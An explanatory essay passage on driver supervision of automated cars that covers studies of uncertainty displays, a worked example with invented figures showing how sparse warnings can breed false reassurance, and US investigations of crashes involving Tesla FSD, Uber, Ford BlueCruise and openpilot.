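If people can't watch closely all the time, the car could signal when watching matters most. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) studied this idea in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* because drivers who think a system is infallible may misuse it, with severe consequences when it fails. They argued that few earlier studies had clearly shown a benefit from displaying the system's uncertainty to drivers.

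Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, used a driving simulator to test a display that showed how uncertain the system was with a stylised heartbeat and a number. Participants did a visual search task while the car drove. With the display, they adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, understood the situation better before it became critical, and took over more safely. The display also helped them match their trust to what the system could do.

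However, the display significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with the search task. Interrupting another task matters little in a car that needs constant supervision, but it would matter in one meant to free the driver for other work. The extra workload is a problem in both, since the display gives drivers one more thing to watch.

In a simulator, researchers can script both the failures and the display. On the road, the display depends on the car's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may be wrong for the same reason as its driving. Whether it still helps depends on how many failures come with a warning:

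share of failures caught = f × u + (1 − f) × c

Here f is the share of failures that the display warns about, u is the chance that the driver is watching after a warning, and c is that chance when the display shows no warning. Suppose drivers without a display are watching during 60% of failures. Drivers with a display are watching 90% of the time after a warning and 40% of the time when it shows none, and every driver who is watching catches the failure.

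| Failures with a warning | Caught with the display | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 45% | 60% |

These invented figures show how an honest display could make driving more dangerous. If it warns about too few failures, the harm from false reassurance outweighs the benefit of the warnings. A chatbot's hedges raise the same problem if a reader assumes every unhedged answer is safe to rely on.

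There is already evidence that self-driving systems can fail to detect conditions they cannot handle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires supervision, relies on cameras, and additional software is supposed to warn drivers when fog or glare impairs them. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, upgraded an investigation covering more than 3.2 million Teslas after finding evidence that this software can fail to detect poor visibility and that some drivers who crashed had not been warned in time, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In some incidents, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

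Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip in Tempe. Its designers could still have used changes in an object's classification to trigger a warning, since several changes in a second show that the software hasn't reliably identified the object. Such a warning could have sounded more than 3 seconds before impact. But classifications may also change rapidly for harmless objects, so the operator might have heard many false alarms and started to ignore them. The warning would also have had to be audible, because she was looking at her phone.

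Ford knew that above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles, so the car could have displayed a warning whenever it passed that speed, without estimating any uncertainty. Designers can tell drivers about a known limit even if the software can't recognise the particular hazard.

A car could also explain its driving in words, but speech is slow. "I may not brake for the stopped car ahead" takes about 3 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, longer than an attentive operator had to start braking in Tempe. Explanations would therefore be more useful before or after a drive than during an emergency. They would also repeat the software's mistakes. An accurate explanation 2.5 seconds before impact would have reassured the operator, because Uber's software predicted that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane.

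### What the crash records leave out

NHTSA is also investigating reports that Teslas using FSD have run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, January 2026) reported that the agency was examining 62 complaints, and that many drivers involved in accidents said the car had given no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Both accounts can be true, and the older research suggests that telling people to watch a reliable machine doesn't ensure they will.

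Systems other than Ford's also have trouble with stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes.

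A driver can crash with a system on without having relied on it too much. One Tesla driver crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The ability to override a machine can introduce mistakes as well as prevent them.

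The number of miles driven doesn't show how safe these systems are either. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that Ford's customers reached a billion miles in autumn 2026. To calculate a crash rate from that total, Ford would need to know about every crash, but it learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Ford would also need to compare the rate with that of people driving similar cars manually on the same highways.

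In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, drawing on insurance data, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Most drivers use it only occasionally, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. By contrast, features that warn the driver or intervene in an emergency reduce insurance claims. The person is still driving while these features monitor for mistakes, so nobody has to stay alert while doing nothing.
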